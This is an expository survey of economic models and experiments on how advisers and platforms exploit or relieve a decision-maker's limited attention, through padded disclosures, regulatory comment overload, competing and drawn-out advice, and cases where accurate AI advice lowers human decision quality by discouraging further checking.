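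How the readers used the check mattered more than who controlled it. Against the same advisers in the first version, the simple rule would have been right 84.4 percent of the time when the reader chose the card and 82.2 percent when the adviser did. So an official with time to verify one figure in a brief should pick the most impressive one. But there were only two cards, so checking one revealed half the evidence. If a case has 50 aspects and the adviser picks the one to prove, the official again sees only the single A from a pool of 50.

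### Hiding a fact among irrelevant ones

A law may require the adviser to hand over a document that could lead the official to reject the project. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, explains how the adviser can obey and still keep the official from reading it. The official needs effort to find out whether an item is relevant and has time to study only a few items properly. The official will approve the project unless something bad turns up, so the adviser would send nothing if the law allowed it. When the law requires the one relevant document, the adviser sends it along with many irrelevant ones.

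Consider again the hypothetical official who approves projects unread because 60 in 100 are good, and to whom avoiding the bad ones is worth 0.2. A ground survey shows whether this project is good, but the official has time to open only five documents. If the file is padded to 50 documents and the official can't tell them apart, the chance of opening the survey is 5/50, or 10 percent.

The official could instead read the headings first, at a cost of 0.01 each, until the survey turns up or only five documents remain, and then open those. With k documents this always finds the survey, and takes (k − 5)(k + 6)/2k headings on average. Compared with opening five at random, it is worthwhile if

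0.2 × (k − 5)/k > 0.01 × (k − 5)(k + 6)/2k,

which simplifies to k < 34.

| Documents sent | What the official does | Chance of finding the survey | Bad projects approved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Opens them all | 100% | 0 |
| 33 | Reads headings | 100% | 0 |
| 35 | Opens five at random | 14% | 34.3 |
| 50 | Opens five at random | 10% | 36 |
| 500 | Opens five at random | 1% | 39.6 |

Adding a few irrelevant items achieves nothing, because the official just reads more headings. Persson proves that the adviser will therefore send the relevant item either alone or with enough irrelevant ones to make the official give up looking. If irrelevant items take almost no effort to produce, the official's chance of finding the relevant one falls toward zero, and the disclosure law has no effect. Real officials presumably give up more gradually than the table implies.

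A good index or search tool makes padding harder. If the effort of reading a heading falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the adviser must pad the bundle to 394 documents before the official stops looking. This helps only if the headings are accurate and the adviser has no more documents to add.

Banks probably use this tactic. Persson cites a Pew Health Group analysis of checking accounts at the ten largest American banks, whose disclosure statements had a median length of 111 pages. None of the banks put the key fee information on a single page. Length alone does not prove intent, since a bank's lawyers may add pages only to protect it from lawsuits.

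### What a swamped reader should infer

In Persson's model, the adviser does not know what the official will conclude from the survey, only that the adviser cannot gain from the official reading it when the official would otherwise approve. Every adviser therefore pads the bundle, whether the project is good or bad, so the official learns nothing about the project from the bundle's size. The official still thinks the project has a 0.6 chance of being good and approves it.

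The inference changes if the adviser knows what the survey shows. An adviser with a good survey would put it on top, where the official can check it in a minute. Thick, unsorted bundles would then come only from advisers with bad surveys, and the official should reject those projects without opening any documents. Economists apply the same reasoning to withheld evidence. If readers assume the worst about what an adviser withholds, every adviser with something better than the worst has a reason to disclose it.

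Thick bundles may also have innocent causes, such as a cautious lawyer or an office that forwards everything. Suppose that all bad projects arrive in thick bundles, and so does a share h of the good ones. The probability that a project in a thick bundle is good is then

0.6h / (0.6h + 0.4),

which is at least 0.5 only if h is at least 2/3. Opening five documents at random and not finding the survey does not change this, because the official is equally likely to miss a good survey and a bad one. Burying the survey therefore works only if at least two-thirds of good projects come in thick bundles too. An organization can defeat the tactic by making short, sorted submissions normal, so that a thick one arouses suspicion.

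The official also has to draw the inference. In the urn experiment, when the adviser could have shown every ball but showed none, readers still guessed 10 to 15 points too high. An unsorted bundle is a less obvious warning than showing nothing, so officials may well underreact to it even more.

### Overload that nobody planned

Competing suppliers can overload a reader without any of them intending to. In another part of Persson's model, many suppliers each want approval for a different project, and the official can study only two projects closely. Sending a summary has a cost. When the cost is high, only suppliers with promising projects apply, and the official can pick any two without reading the summaries. As the cost falls, suppliers with weaker projects also apply, and the official has to read summaries to screen them out. When sending a summary is almost free, so many weak projects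 arrive that screening is no longer worthwhile, and the official picks at random. With 10 promising projects and 190 weak ones, each random pick has a 5 percent chance of being promising.

Each supplier ignores the trouble its summary causes everyone else, which is why Persson compares overload to pollution. Suppliers also lose their reason to improve a project, since the official is unlikely to notice. A fee or a limit on applications can leave the official better off, even with fewer projects to choose from.

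Sweden let savers choose five of 456 pension funds, and a third made no choice and got the default fund. Persson thinks overload is a likely reason, though some savers may have trusted the default.

The suppliers in this model promote different projects, so a supplier whose project the official would approve anyway gains whenever a rival takes up the official's attention. When rivals inform the official about the same project, competition can make their reports more informative.

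### Why rules on format help only in part

If padding defeats a disclosure law, lawmakers can also dictate the format, for instance by requiring the survey's result at the top of a one-page summary. This stops padding, but Persson objects that the adviser may respond by complicating the project itself. For example, a landlord can split the rent into charges for maintenance, parking, laundry and moving in, and disclose each one clearly.

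Splitting a fact makes it much harder to find. If the case against the road depends on three documents together, the chance that five picked at random from 50 include all three is

(5 × 4 × 3)/(50 × 49 × 48),

or about 1 in 2,000. With more splitting, each piece becomes too small to change the official's mind even if the official reads it. Persson concludes that regulators may have to control the design of the product and not just what its seller discloses.

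This seems too pessimistic when the pieces have a natural total. A rule can require the adviser to report the road's full lifetime cost, however many budget lines it is spread across. Such a rule is harder to write for a mixture of flood risk, noise and lost farmland, which has no agreed total.

### Overload in US rulemaking

American agencies must by law let the public comment on most new rules and consider everything they receive. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that this lets well-funded groups dominate an agency by sending it more than it can absorb. Comments have no length limit, unlike briefs in appeal courts. Wagner calls this lack of limits "filter failure", a phrase from the writer Clay Shirky. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency spent 1,600 hours in a single week processing the comments on one rule, which drew 481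 commenters.

A swamped reader should treat a thick submission as a bad sign, but the agency cannot set it aside for that reason, because the sender can sue. Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam described the tactic in a book on regulation more than thirty years before Wagner quoted it. They wrote that when a company cannot legally withhold a damaging fact, its best tactic is to "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material".

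In Wagner's data on the EPA's rules for toxic air pollutants, industry sent more than 76 percent of the comments and took part in every rulemaking. Public-interest groups, together with state and local regulators, sent about 5 percent and took part in fewer than half. After the comments, the agency made an average of more than ten changes that weakened each rule and two that strengthened it.

These figures do not show that volume caused the imbalance. Groups with little money would send fewer comments even if every comment were limited to one page, and some of industry's technical corrections were presumably right. Wagner concedes that the studies do not identify the cause and says only that they are consistent with the argument.

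The legal scholar Steven Croley argued in 2008 that agencies hear from too many sources for any one group to control what they know. Wagner replies that access to an agency is of little use to a group that cannot afford to read the record. Learner (2011), in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, agrees that overload obscures the information that matters most for a decision, though Learner runs an environmental advocacy group, which is on the side Wagner describes as losing.

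A follow-up study, *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), has drawn more criticism. It examined the air-pollution rules from the first discussions onward. Senator Elizabeth Warren used it to argue that industry had 170 times as many informal contacts with the EPA as public-interest groups did before the agency published its proposals. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Sen. Warren’s Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking* disputes that use of the study. The 170-fold figure measures access to the agency, not whether anyone buried a fact in volume.

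Page limits would probably reduce the volume. The political scientist Cary Coglianese found that groups suing the EPA drop issues partly because courts limit the length of briefs. But a group that has to choose will keep whatever helps its case, so a page limit leads it to select evidence instead of burying it. Farina and colleagues suggest requiring particular items, which leaves the adviser less to choose from, although their results show that shrinking a moderate pool can also reduce what the reader learns. An official who limits a brief to ten pages could require a few items, such as the ground survey, and let the adviser fill the rest.

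## Several advisers and advice over time

An official with a single adviser can only read that adviser's report or ignore it. With two advisers, the official can respond to a poor report by reading the other one. An official who listens to an adviser over several hours can stop listening at any point. Either possibility may lead an adviser to disclose more, depending on how much effort attention takes and what the adviser wants.

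### Two advisers with rival projects

In *Competitive Disclosure of Information to a Rationally Inattentive Consumer*, Jain and Whitmeyer (2021) study two advisers promoting different options to a reader who must choose one. Their leading example is a doctor choosing between two drugs, whose makers decide how much of their trial results to publish. They cite an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim the research relevant to general practice published in one month.

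Suppose the official must choose between a northern and a southern route for the road. Each route is good with probability 0.3, independently of the other, and each has an adviser who wants it chosen. A good route is worth 1 to the official and a bad one 0. The advisers commit to their reports in advance, but the official sees how informative a report is only after opening it. After taking in as much of one report as seems worthwhile, the official decides whether to open the other. The attention cost is again quadratic, with k multiplying the squared change in the probability that a route is good.

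If attention is free, full disclosure by both advisers cannot last. Suppose the official opens the northern report first. If it shows that the route is good, the official chooses it, and if it shows that the route is bad, the official takes the southern route without reading the other report. The northern adviser therefore wins 30 percent of the time. But this adviser could make the bad news slightly less conclusive, leaving a 1 percent chance that the route is good. Because reading is free, the official then opens the southern report too, and 70 percent of the time it shows a bad route. In those cases the official chooses the northern route for its 1 percent chance of being good, which raises the northern adviser's overall chance of winning to about 79 percent.

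A small attention cost defeats this trick, because the official won't open a second report to find out whether a route beats a 1 percent chance. But the second adviser can now gain by disclosing less. With k = 0.25 and full disclosure, the official skims the first report until the probability that its route is good is either 0 or 46 percent. At 46 percent, the official reads the second report until certain, and the second route wins only if it is good, which happens 30 percent of the time. If the second adviser instead recommends enough bad routes that a favorable message is right only 53 percent of the time, that is still better than 46 percent, and the second route wins 57 percent of the time.

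With a prior of 0.3, full disclosure becomes an equilibrium once k reaches about 0.83. At k = 1, for example, the official wants to learn about only one route, and skims until its probability is 0.05 or 0.55. At 0.55 the official chooses that route, and at 0.05 takes the other without reading about it. Each outcome is equally likely, so each adviser wins half the time. If one adviser withholds information, the official can ignore that report and learn the same amount about the other route instead. The adviser who withheld still wins half the time, and so gains nothing. The official can switch reports in this way because knowing about one route is a substitute for knowing about the other, and because an inattentive official has left part of the rival's report unread.

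The next table is a new calculation from Jain and Whitmeyer's formulas and shows whether the official benefits. The first row uses the equilibrium for free attention, in which each adviser's report leads to posteriors spread evenly between 0 and 0.6.

| k | What the advisers disclose | Chance of choosing a good route | Attention cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Part | 40% | 0 | 0.400 |
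| 0.85 | Everything | 45% | 0.074 | 0.374 |
| 1 | Everything | 43% | 0.063 | 0.363 |
| 1.25 | Everything | 40% | 0.050 | 0.350 |
| 2 | Everything | 36% | 0.031 | 0.331 |

When k is between 0.83 and 1.25, the official makes better decisions than with free attention. Above 1.25, the official reads so little that the advantage disappears. But the official's net payoff is lower in every row with an attention cost. The same holds for any prior up to 0.5, because the net payoff with full disclosure and costly attention is at most 1.25 times the prior, compared with 1.33 times the prior when attention is free. As with the single biased adviser, the gain from inattention goes to whoever else the decision affects.

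Besides full disclosure, there is always another equilibrium in which neither adviser discloses anything. The official expects both reports to be empty and opens neither, so any information an adviser included would go unnoticed. An organization can prevent this by having advisers announce what their reports will cover. An adviser who promised even a little information would then attract the official's attention and could design the report to win most of the time.

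Jain and Whitmeyer show that full disclosure still occurs if the official can see in advance how informative the reports are, or if one route starts out somewhat more promising than the other. It also occurs if the official can reject both routes, as long as rejection is not too attractive. However, the argument assumes that the official can easily find and open the rival's report. With hundreds of suppliers, the official would again face the overload described in the previous section.

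### Keeping a reader listening

Many officials get advice in a meeting or a series of memos, and can stop listening before the adviser has finished. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) models this with an adviser who wants approval and needs time to produce evidence. At each moment the adviser chooses what to investigate, and both parties see the result. The official then approves, rejects or keeps listening. The adviser cannot make binding promises about what to investigate next.

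The following example keeps the prior of 0.3 and the gain or loss of 1/2 from the calculations for a single biased adviser. The adviser goes through the project's possible flaws one by one. Fatal flaws turn up at an average rate of one per hour if the project is bad and never if it is good, so the official becomes more optimistic as long as none turns up. The probability that the project is good reaches 0.5 after 51 minutes without a fatal flaw and 0.6 after 75 minutes.

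An adviser who stops at 0.5 sends the report that is best in the free-attention benchmark. An official with any listening cost would ignore that report, so the adviser has to go beyond 0.5.

| Posterior at which the adviser stops | Length if no flaw appears | Average listening time | Approved, of 100 | Bad projects among them | Official's gain from better decisions | Highest hourly cost the official will accept |
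|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 51 min | 39 min | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 63 min | 46 min | 55 | 25 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| 0.60 | 75 min | 53 min | 50 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| 0.75 | 117 min | 71 min | 40 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.084 |
| 0.90 | 183 min | 95 min | 33 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.084 |

If each hour of listening lowers the official's payoff by 0.05, the official will listen to an adviser who continues to 0.6, but not to one who stops at 0.55. The last two rows show that being more thorough helps an adviser attract a listener only up to a point. Continuing to 0.9 instead of 0.75 prevents seven more bad approvals, but the extra listening time cancels out the benefit.

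The adviser continues to 0.6 because the official expects more evidence. At 0.5 the official would be willing to approve if the evidence ended there, so the adviser would like to stop. But if the adviser pauses at 0.5, the official assumes that the checks will soon resume and waits for them. Since stopping early does not bring approval, the adviser carries on, as the official expected.

A pessimistic expectation is also self-fulfilling. If the official expects the adviser to stop once the posterior reaches 0.5, listening is pointless and the official rejects the project at once. The adviser then has only a moment to change the official's mind, and so tries the pitch most likely to succeed immediately, which would raise the posterior to just 0.5. The official was therefore right not to listen. Che and colleagues prove that this breakdown can happen however little effort listening takes.

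As that cost falls, the adviser can succeed with less evidence. In the example, an adviser who checks for flaws can win approval at most about 52 percent of the time when an hour costs 0.05, and about 59 percent when it costs 0.01. But a low cost does not guarantee such a high approval rate. Che and colleagues prove that as the cost approaches zero, there are equilibria with every approval rate between 30 percent, the rate under full disclosure, and 60 percent. The outcome depends on how much evidence the official expects. An organization can influence that expectation by publishing a list of checks that every adviser must complete before asking for a decision.

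The adviser's choice of evidence also depends on how close the official is to approving. Ruling out flaws works well when the official needs only a little more reassurance. If the official is skeptical and demands near certainty (a posterior above about 0.94), the adviser may instead search for one dramatic piece of good news, because slow reassurance would take too long. An adviser who wants approval regardless of the facts will often discuss possible flaws frankly, so such a discussion doesn't show that the adviser is neutral. The official learns more from when the adviser stops checking.

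### Advisers who want attention

Some advisers care less about the decision than about how long the official keeps reading. In Dall'Ara's one-shot model, an adviser who values attention has a reason to give some readers more useful information. When advice arrives over time, such an adviser can also hold back useful information to make the reader wait.

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) models an online platform that earns money from its users' attention. The platform knows what the user wants to find out and controls everything the user sees. The user can process only a limited amount of information per unit of time, loses by waiting, and can leave at any moment.

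In their example, the user must choose between two actions that are equally likely to be right. The right action is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and each unit of time reduces the payoff by 2. A user who controlled the content would choose a message that is right 73 percent of the time and takes 0.11 units of time to arrive on average, for a net payoff of 0.24. The platform can instead provide a message that is right 92 percent of the time but takes 0.40 units to arrive. The user's net payoff falls to 0.02, but the user stays because this is better than leaving and guessing.

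The platform can go slightly further, until the user is indifferent between staying and leaving. Hébert and Zhong prove that, in general, a user who can leave at any time still ends up no better off than with no information at all. The platform does this by sending mostly irrelevant material, with an occasional item so informative that the user decides at once. Until then, any other news leaves the user at least as uncertain as at the start.

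Decision quality is a misleading measure of such a platform. The user in the example makes the right choice more often than with self-chosen content, but the harm is in the time spent. For a public decision, the better choices might even justify that time, but an evaluator should count the other uses an official has for it.

Limiting how suddenly news can change a user's mind can protect the user. In some cases, if beliefs can move only gradually, the platform and the user have the same interests, and the user gets the full benefit of the information. An official therefore has some reason to ask for regular interim findings instead of waiting for one decisive memo.

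In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) remove the limit on how fast the reader can process information, so the adviser causes any delay. The longest an adviser can hold a reader, on average, is then the value of full information divided by the cost of waiting per hour. For the official in the road example, full information is worth 0.15. If an hour costs 0.05, the adviser can make the official wait an average of three hours for a fact the adviser could have disclosed immediately.

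One way to do this is to give the official a one-in-three chance of hearing the answer at the end of each hour. That chance is worth 0.15/3, or 0.05, which equals the value of the official's hour. An official who hears nothing is back in the original position, and the hours already lost are no reason to leave. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a streaming service that follows each advertisement with either the content or another advertisement.

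They also consider an adviser who wants both attention and approval. With two states and two actions, this adviser does best by concentrating on one aim, either holding the official's attention for as long as possible and then telling the truth, or delivering a single persuasive report at a fixed time. That report must be informative enough to make the wait worthwhile.

Reading time is a poor guide to the value of a platform, just as it is for a single brief. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) compares two cases in which a platform changes its content and session lengths rise. The user benefits in one case and is worse off in the other, but the platform can't tell from session lengths which case it is in. In the harmful case, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits, so the platform learns of the harm only after losing the user.

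### When promises about later reports matter

The adviser who wants approval gains most from the ability to make binding promises. If the adviser in the hearing example could commit to continuing until 0.6, they would not need to rely on the official's optimism and could rule out the equilibrium in which the official refuses to listen. As the cost of listening fell, this adviser could secure close to 60 approvals in 100. Without that commitment, 60 is only one of many possible outcomes.

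The optimistic equilibrium also depends on listening costs that shrink when the adviser has little left to say. Suppose the official instead loses a fixed amount by attending each meeting. When the posterior is just below 0.6, one more meeting can add almost nothing, so the official approves without it. The adviser's stopping point is then a little below 0.6, and the same reasoning keeps lowering it until it reaches 0.5, where listening is worthless. Che and colleagues find that only the equilibrium without persuasion survives. A binding agenda is therefore more important to the adviser when meetings have a fixed length.

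An adviser who wants only attention does not need to make promises about the distant future. In Hébert and Zhong's solution, the user never expects more than the minimum needed to stay, so the platform has no generous promise to break. The solution holds even if the platform already knows the answer, because revealing it would only make the user leave.

A promise to disclose everything after three hours looks more fragile, because the adviser would then want to ask for three more. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the adviser can solve this by releasing the information in installments. In the road example, a first installment after one hour could move the official's probability from 0.3 to either 0.2 or 0.8. In both cases, learning the rest is worth 0.10, enough to keep the official's attention for only two more hours. A second installment could move the probability to 0.1 or 0.9, so that learning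 the rest is worth 0.05, enough for one more hour. The adviser cannot restart the three hours, because the official keeps what they have already learned. The official therefore only has to trust the adviser to deliver the next installment.

A single attention-seeking adviser can keep every promise and still leave the official with no net gain. This suggests that binding an adviser to a schedule does little to protect the official from delay.

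### Rivals for the same attention

Competition may be a better defense. In *Dynamic Competition for Attention*, Knoepfle (2024) studies several advisers who each have some information about the same question and release it over time to attract as much attention as possible. Knoepfle gives a condition under which all of their information can reach the reader in equilibrium. Each adviser then receives attention in proportion to the residual value of their information, which is what it adds to everything the others know.

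This rewards advisers for having information that others lack. If two advisers hold the same ground survey, the second copy adds nothing, and if one of them tried to stretch it over three hours, the official would turn to the other. An adviser who is the only one with the traffic forecast can still make the official wait for it. An organization could shorten the wait by giving a second adviser access to the same data.

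An earlier version of the paper, Knoepfle (2022), describes an equilibrium in which the reader gets all the information in the shortest possible time. It also finds that when advisers choose how much to find out, giving everyone more information at the start can reduce the total amount of information. This is presumably because an adviser gains less attention from researching a question that the public material already partly answers.

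## When honest AI advice makes the reader stop checking

An official who gets an accurate hint from an AI system may decide that the hint is enough and leave the file unopened. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study how this affects decisions. In their model, the reader first receives the advice, understands it without effort and knows how reliable it is. The reader then chooses how much more to find out, for instance by ordering tests or opening records, and finally acts. This follow-up takes effort, and its cost is posterior-separable.

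The AI's advice can lower the quality of the official's decisions, even though the AI has no aims of its own and adds to what the official could find out anyway. The advisers in earlier sections, by contrast, controlled everything the official saw.

### The convexity test

Let G(p) be the decision quality of a reader who starts from the belief p and then checks as much as is worthwhile. Decision quality is G at the prior without AI, and the average of G over the beliefs the AI's messages produce with it. Those beliefs must average to the prior, so AI can lower decision quality only if a straight line between two points on the curve G passes below the curve at the prior.

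If G is convex, meaning it never bulges upward, no such line exists. Chen and colleagues prove that advice can never lower decision quality, whatever the prior, exactly when G is convex. If G bulges upward between two beliefs, an AI whose two messages lead to those beliefs will lower decision quality on average.

### Why two states are safe

In the Shannon-cost example, the official reads until the probability that the project is good reaches 0.9 or 0.1. Starting from any belief p between those values, the official is right 90 percent of the time. If p is outside that range, the official decides without reading and is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The probability of being right, G(p), is therefore the largest of 1 − p, 0.9 and p, which is convex.

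Suppose an AI moves the official's prior from 0.3 to 0.05 for half of the projects and to 0.55 for the other half. At 0.55, the official reads on and is right 90 percent of the time, as before. At 0.05, the official stops reading but is already right 95 percent of the time. Overall accuracy rises from 90 to 92.5 percent. With two states, advice that stops the official from checking leaves the official at least as certain as checking would have.

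Chen and colleagues prove this for any actions, payoffs and posterior-separable cost. Without checking, decision quality plotted against the reader's belief is a convex curve made of straight pieces, one for each action. Where checking is worthwhile, it moves the reader's belief to one end or the other of an interval, so a straight line between the ends replaces that stretch of the curve. This replacement keeps the curve convex. The two-state theorem for well-meaning advisers also depends on beliefs moving along a single line.

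*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) had already proved a special case with two states, two actions and the Shannon cost. In its model, a machine reads one of two pieces of evidence perfectly. The project is certainly bad if that piece is negative, but the person still has to examine the other piece if it is positive.

Overall accuracy always improves in their model, but particular errors can become more common. Suppose that only 6 projects in 100 are good. The official from the example above rejects them all unread and is right 94 times. Now a machine proves that 80 of the projects are bad, leaving 20 that each have a 0.3 chance of being good. The official reads about those, approves 5 and is right about 18 of the 20. Adding the 80 bad projects correctly rejected brings the total to 98. But about half the time, one of the approved projects is bad, whereas before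 the official approved no bad projects.

The official also works harder than before. According to *Human and Machine*, this happens to the people who are most pressed for time. They would not have looked without the machine, but it gives them a short list worth looking at.

### A third state

In Chen and colleagues' first example of harm, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 for a severe case, 1 for a low-risk case and −3 for a patient whom it would harm, and these cases have probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Not treating is worth 0, and the doctor has a Shannon cost with λ = 1. An AI then identifies severe cases perfectly but does not distinguish between the other two kinds.

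| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases treated, of 10 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Low-risk cases treated, of 30 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Patients harmed by treatment, of 60 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Decision quality per patient | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Attention cost | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net payoff | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without AI, the chance of finding a severe case makes it worthwhile to examine patients, and the doctor also finds many of the low-risk cases. Once the AI has picked out the severe cases, the doctor can find only gains of 1 among patients who are twice as likely to be harmed. Examining them is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor sends them all away untreated. The AI improves two of the three kinds of decision, but the lost benefit to low-risk patients outweighs both improvements.

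Decision quality falls by 17.6 percent, but the doctor is better off because the effort she saves outweighs her loss from worse decisions. The earlier test for omissions applies here in reverse, where W is the decision's importance to everyone affected relative to its importance to the doctor alone. The AI does more harm than good if W times the loss in decision quality (0.064) exceeds the saving in effort (0.244), which happens when W is above 3.8. That seems easy to reach when the doctor's stake is professional and the patient's is health.

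Under the Shannon cost, free advice never lowers the reader's net payoff, because any check the reader would have made without the advice takes no more effort, on average, after it. Other costs lack this property. When Chen and colleagues give the doctor a quadratic cost, a different prior and a different AI, the advice lowers decision quality from 1.113 to 0.863 and net payoff from 0.629 to 0.496, so the doctor would prefer not to see it.

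### A routine category that draws attention from urgent ones

A third state does not always make advice harmful. Boyacı and colleagues add a third state with its own correct decision to their model, and accuracy still always improves. Chen and colleagues show that, under the Shannon cost, advice is safe in any classification task where a correct label is worth the same in every category. It is also safe with three categories of unequal value, but it can do harm with four.

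In one example, a clinician sorts patients into three urgent categories and one routine category. A correct urgent label is worth 30 and a correct routine label is worth 5. Urgent patients make up 38% of the total, split equally among the three categories, and the other 62% are routine. Attention takes great effort (λ = 100). Without AI, a blind guess at one of the urgent categories is worth 3.8 on average and a guess of "routine" only 3.1, so the clinician never uses the routine label and spends all the available effort telling the urgent categories apart.

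An AI then sorts the patients into two groups. A patient has a 70 percent chance of being routine in the larger group, which has 80 patients, and a 30 percent chance in the smaller one. "Routine" is now the better guess in the larger group, at 3.5 against 3.0. The clinician chooses it for 85 percent of those patients and nearly stops distinguishing the urgent ones. The patient counts in this table are new calculations from the paper's formulas.

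| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients labeled correctly, of 38 | 15.3 | 7.2 |
| Routine patients labeled correctly, of 62 | 0 | 48.0 |
| All patients labeled correctly, of 100 | 15.3 | 55.2 |
| Decision quality per patient | 4.594 | 4.567 |
| Attention cost | 0.402 | 0.218 |

Decision quality falls by only 0.6 percent, so the example is weak evidence of serious harm. It is more worrying that half as many urgent patients are labeled correctly, even though the overall share of correct labels more than triples. The AI would look very successful to anyone who judged it by that share.

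Chen and colleagues also derive a test for whether this can happen. Let w be the value of a correct label in a category and E = exp(w/λ). Suppose that the reader already uses some set of labels i and that advice can bring a new label k into use. Some advice lowers decision quality if

w_k E_k / (E_k − 1) < [Σ w_i E_i / (E_i − 1)²] / [1 + Σ 1/(E_i − 1)].

The left side measures what the new label contributes, and the right side measures what the other labels lose when it is added. In the example, the two sides are 102.5 and 103.7, so the harm is slight. With only two urgent categories, the right side would be 98.5, and adding the routine category could not do any harm.

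### Better advice can first hurt and then help

An AI that diagnosed every patient perfectly would raise decision quality in the treatment example to 0.6, because the doctor would treat all the severe and low-risk cases and nobody else. So as advice improves from none to perfect, decision quality falls at some point and then recovers.

Suppose developers first introduce the AI that detects only severe cases, for a growing share of patients. Decision quality falls from 0.364 to 0.300. They then gradually replace it with the perfect AI, and decision quality rises from 0.300 to 0.600, returning to 0.364 once about 21 percent of patients have the perfect version. At every step the doctor gets more information than before, in Blackwell's sense. Chen and colleagues prove that such a path exists whenever some advice is harmful.

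The advice can have to improve much more before decision quality recovers. In another of their examples, the reader has a safe action that is always worth 3 and two bold ones, each worth 6 in one extreme state and −12 in the other. Without AI, the reader investigates and always chooses a bold action, for a decision quality of 5.36. A rough hint from an AI leaves the reader unsure half the time, and the reader then mostly stops investigating and takes the safe action. Decision quality falls to 4.42, compared with 5.72 under perfect advice. Along the same kind of path, the AI would have to reveal the whole truth about 72 percent of the time before the reader decided as well as without it.

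The dip in decision quality depends on the order of improvements. If the developers had gone straight from no AI to perfect diagnoses for a growing share of patients, decision quality would have risen from the start. A partial version can worsen decisions if it is good enough that the doctor stops checking but can't adequately replace the check.

### Advice that is easier to interpret

So far the reader has understood the advice without effort. Chen and colleagues also consider a reader who must spend attention deciphering it, which reduces the reader's payoff by λ₁ for each unit of Shannon information. In their numerical example, the reader chooses 1, 2 or 3 and gets 4 minus the square of the error, and checking the facts directly reduces the payoff by λ = 1.5 per unit. Without AI, decision quality is 3.712.

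| λ₁, the cost of interpreting the advice | Decision quality | Reader's net gain from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.467 | 0.226 |
| 0.18 | 3.462 | 0.102 |
| 0.30 | 3.479 | 0.032 |
| 0.40 | 3.599 | 0.001 |
| 0.414 | 3.712 | 0 |

When λ₁, the difficulty of interpreting the advice, is 0.414, the reader ignores the advice, checks the facts and decides as well as without AI. As the advice becomes easier to interpret, the reader relies on it more and checks less, and decision quality falls. Decision quality is lowest, at 3.452, when λ₁ is about 0.23. The reader then takes in less of the advice than if interpreting it took no effort, but still enough to discourage checking.

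The reader's own gain only grows as advice gets easier to understand, so users will ask for clearer explanations even when these make their decisions worse. A clear layout is safer when a brief is the official's only source, because the official then has no better source to neglect.

### When the official can only order a standard test

The guarantee for two states assumes that the official can look slightly more or less closely. Often the official can only choose whether to commission a ground survey. Boyacı and colleagues work through such a case. A project has a 0.5 chance of being good, and ordering a test that is right 70 percent of the time lowers the official's payoff by 0.1. Without a machine, the official orders one test and is right 70 percent of the time.

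A machine then proves that one project in six is bad, which raises the probability that each remaining project is good to 0.6. At that probability, a test would raise accuracy from 60 to 70 percent, which only just covers its cost, and Boyacı and colleagues have the official skip it. The official is right about every project the machine rules out and 60 percent of the others, or 66.7 percent overall. The machine's information is free and perfectly accurate, but it makes the official's decisions worse, even with only two states.

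Boyacı and colleagues find it "not credible" for a model to imply that honest machine advice can lead to more mistakes. They take this as a reason to prefer rational inattention, under which their own result rules that out. Chen and colleagues' doctor example weakens the argument, because rational inattention has the same implication once there are three states. The implication is also not so strange, since the official with the machine makes more mistakes but no longer bears the cost of testing, and the net payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.667.

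### Does free information crowd out effort?

In each of these examples, the harm depends on people checking less once they have advice. Experiments show that people sometimes do check less, but also that free information can make them check more.

In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues asked students to guess whether a jar was red or blue. The jar held 60 balls of its own color and 40 of the other. Each student saw four randomly drawn balls for free and could buy up to five more, at a price that varied by round between 0 and 100 units. A correct guess earned 1,000 units and a wrong one 300. Some students saw all four free balls before deciding how many to buy, some saw two before and two after, and some saw all four afterward. The first wave had 72 students, mostly from a university in Guatemala, and the second had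 84 from a university in the United States.

Suppose a student has seen three red balls and one blue, and will get no more free ones. One or two extra balls cannot overturn the red majority, so buying only one or two is pointless. A calculation from the payoffs above shows that the student should buy only if a ball costs less than about 6 units, and should then buy all five. A student who has seen two red balls and is waiting for two more also believes there is a 69 percent chance that the jar is red. But a single bought ball could combine with the two free ones to change this student's guess, so it is worth buying for up to about 15 units.

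The students behaved as this reasoning implies. When the balls they had seen favored one color, they bought more if they expected further free balls. When the colors were tied, so that even one more ball would settle the guess, expecting free balls led them to buy less. Free information therefore reduces or increases effort depending on when it arrives and how undecided people are. An organization might keep officials checking by promising the AI's advice for later instead of showing it first, but Aycinena and colleagues point out that in their model the extra checking does not improve decisions.

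In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested AI advice by asking participants recruited online to judge whether statements were true or false. Participants had a link to a web search and, in most conditions, an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers measured effort by time spent, clicks on the search link and self-reported use of outside sources. In the first stage, each participant judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate. In the second, each judged 40, eight under each of five policies for using the AI. The preregistration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), set a target of 2,000 participants for the second stage.

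The first stage measured how often people were right at each probability the AI might report, after whatever checking they chose to do, which is very close to G. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but the curve was still convex, so showing them the AI's assessment was better than hiding or blurring it. That agrees with the theorem for two states, even though the participants made reasoning errors that the theorem excludes. The second stage confirmed the result, with accuracy under all five policies within 1.6 percentage points of the accuracy predicted from the curve.

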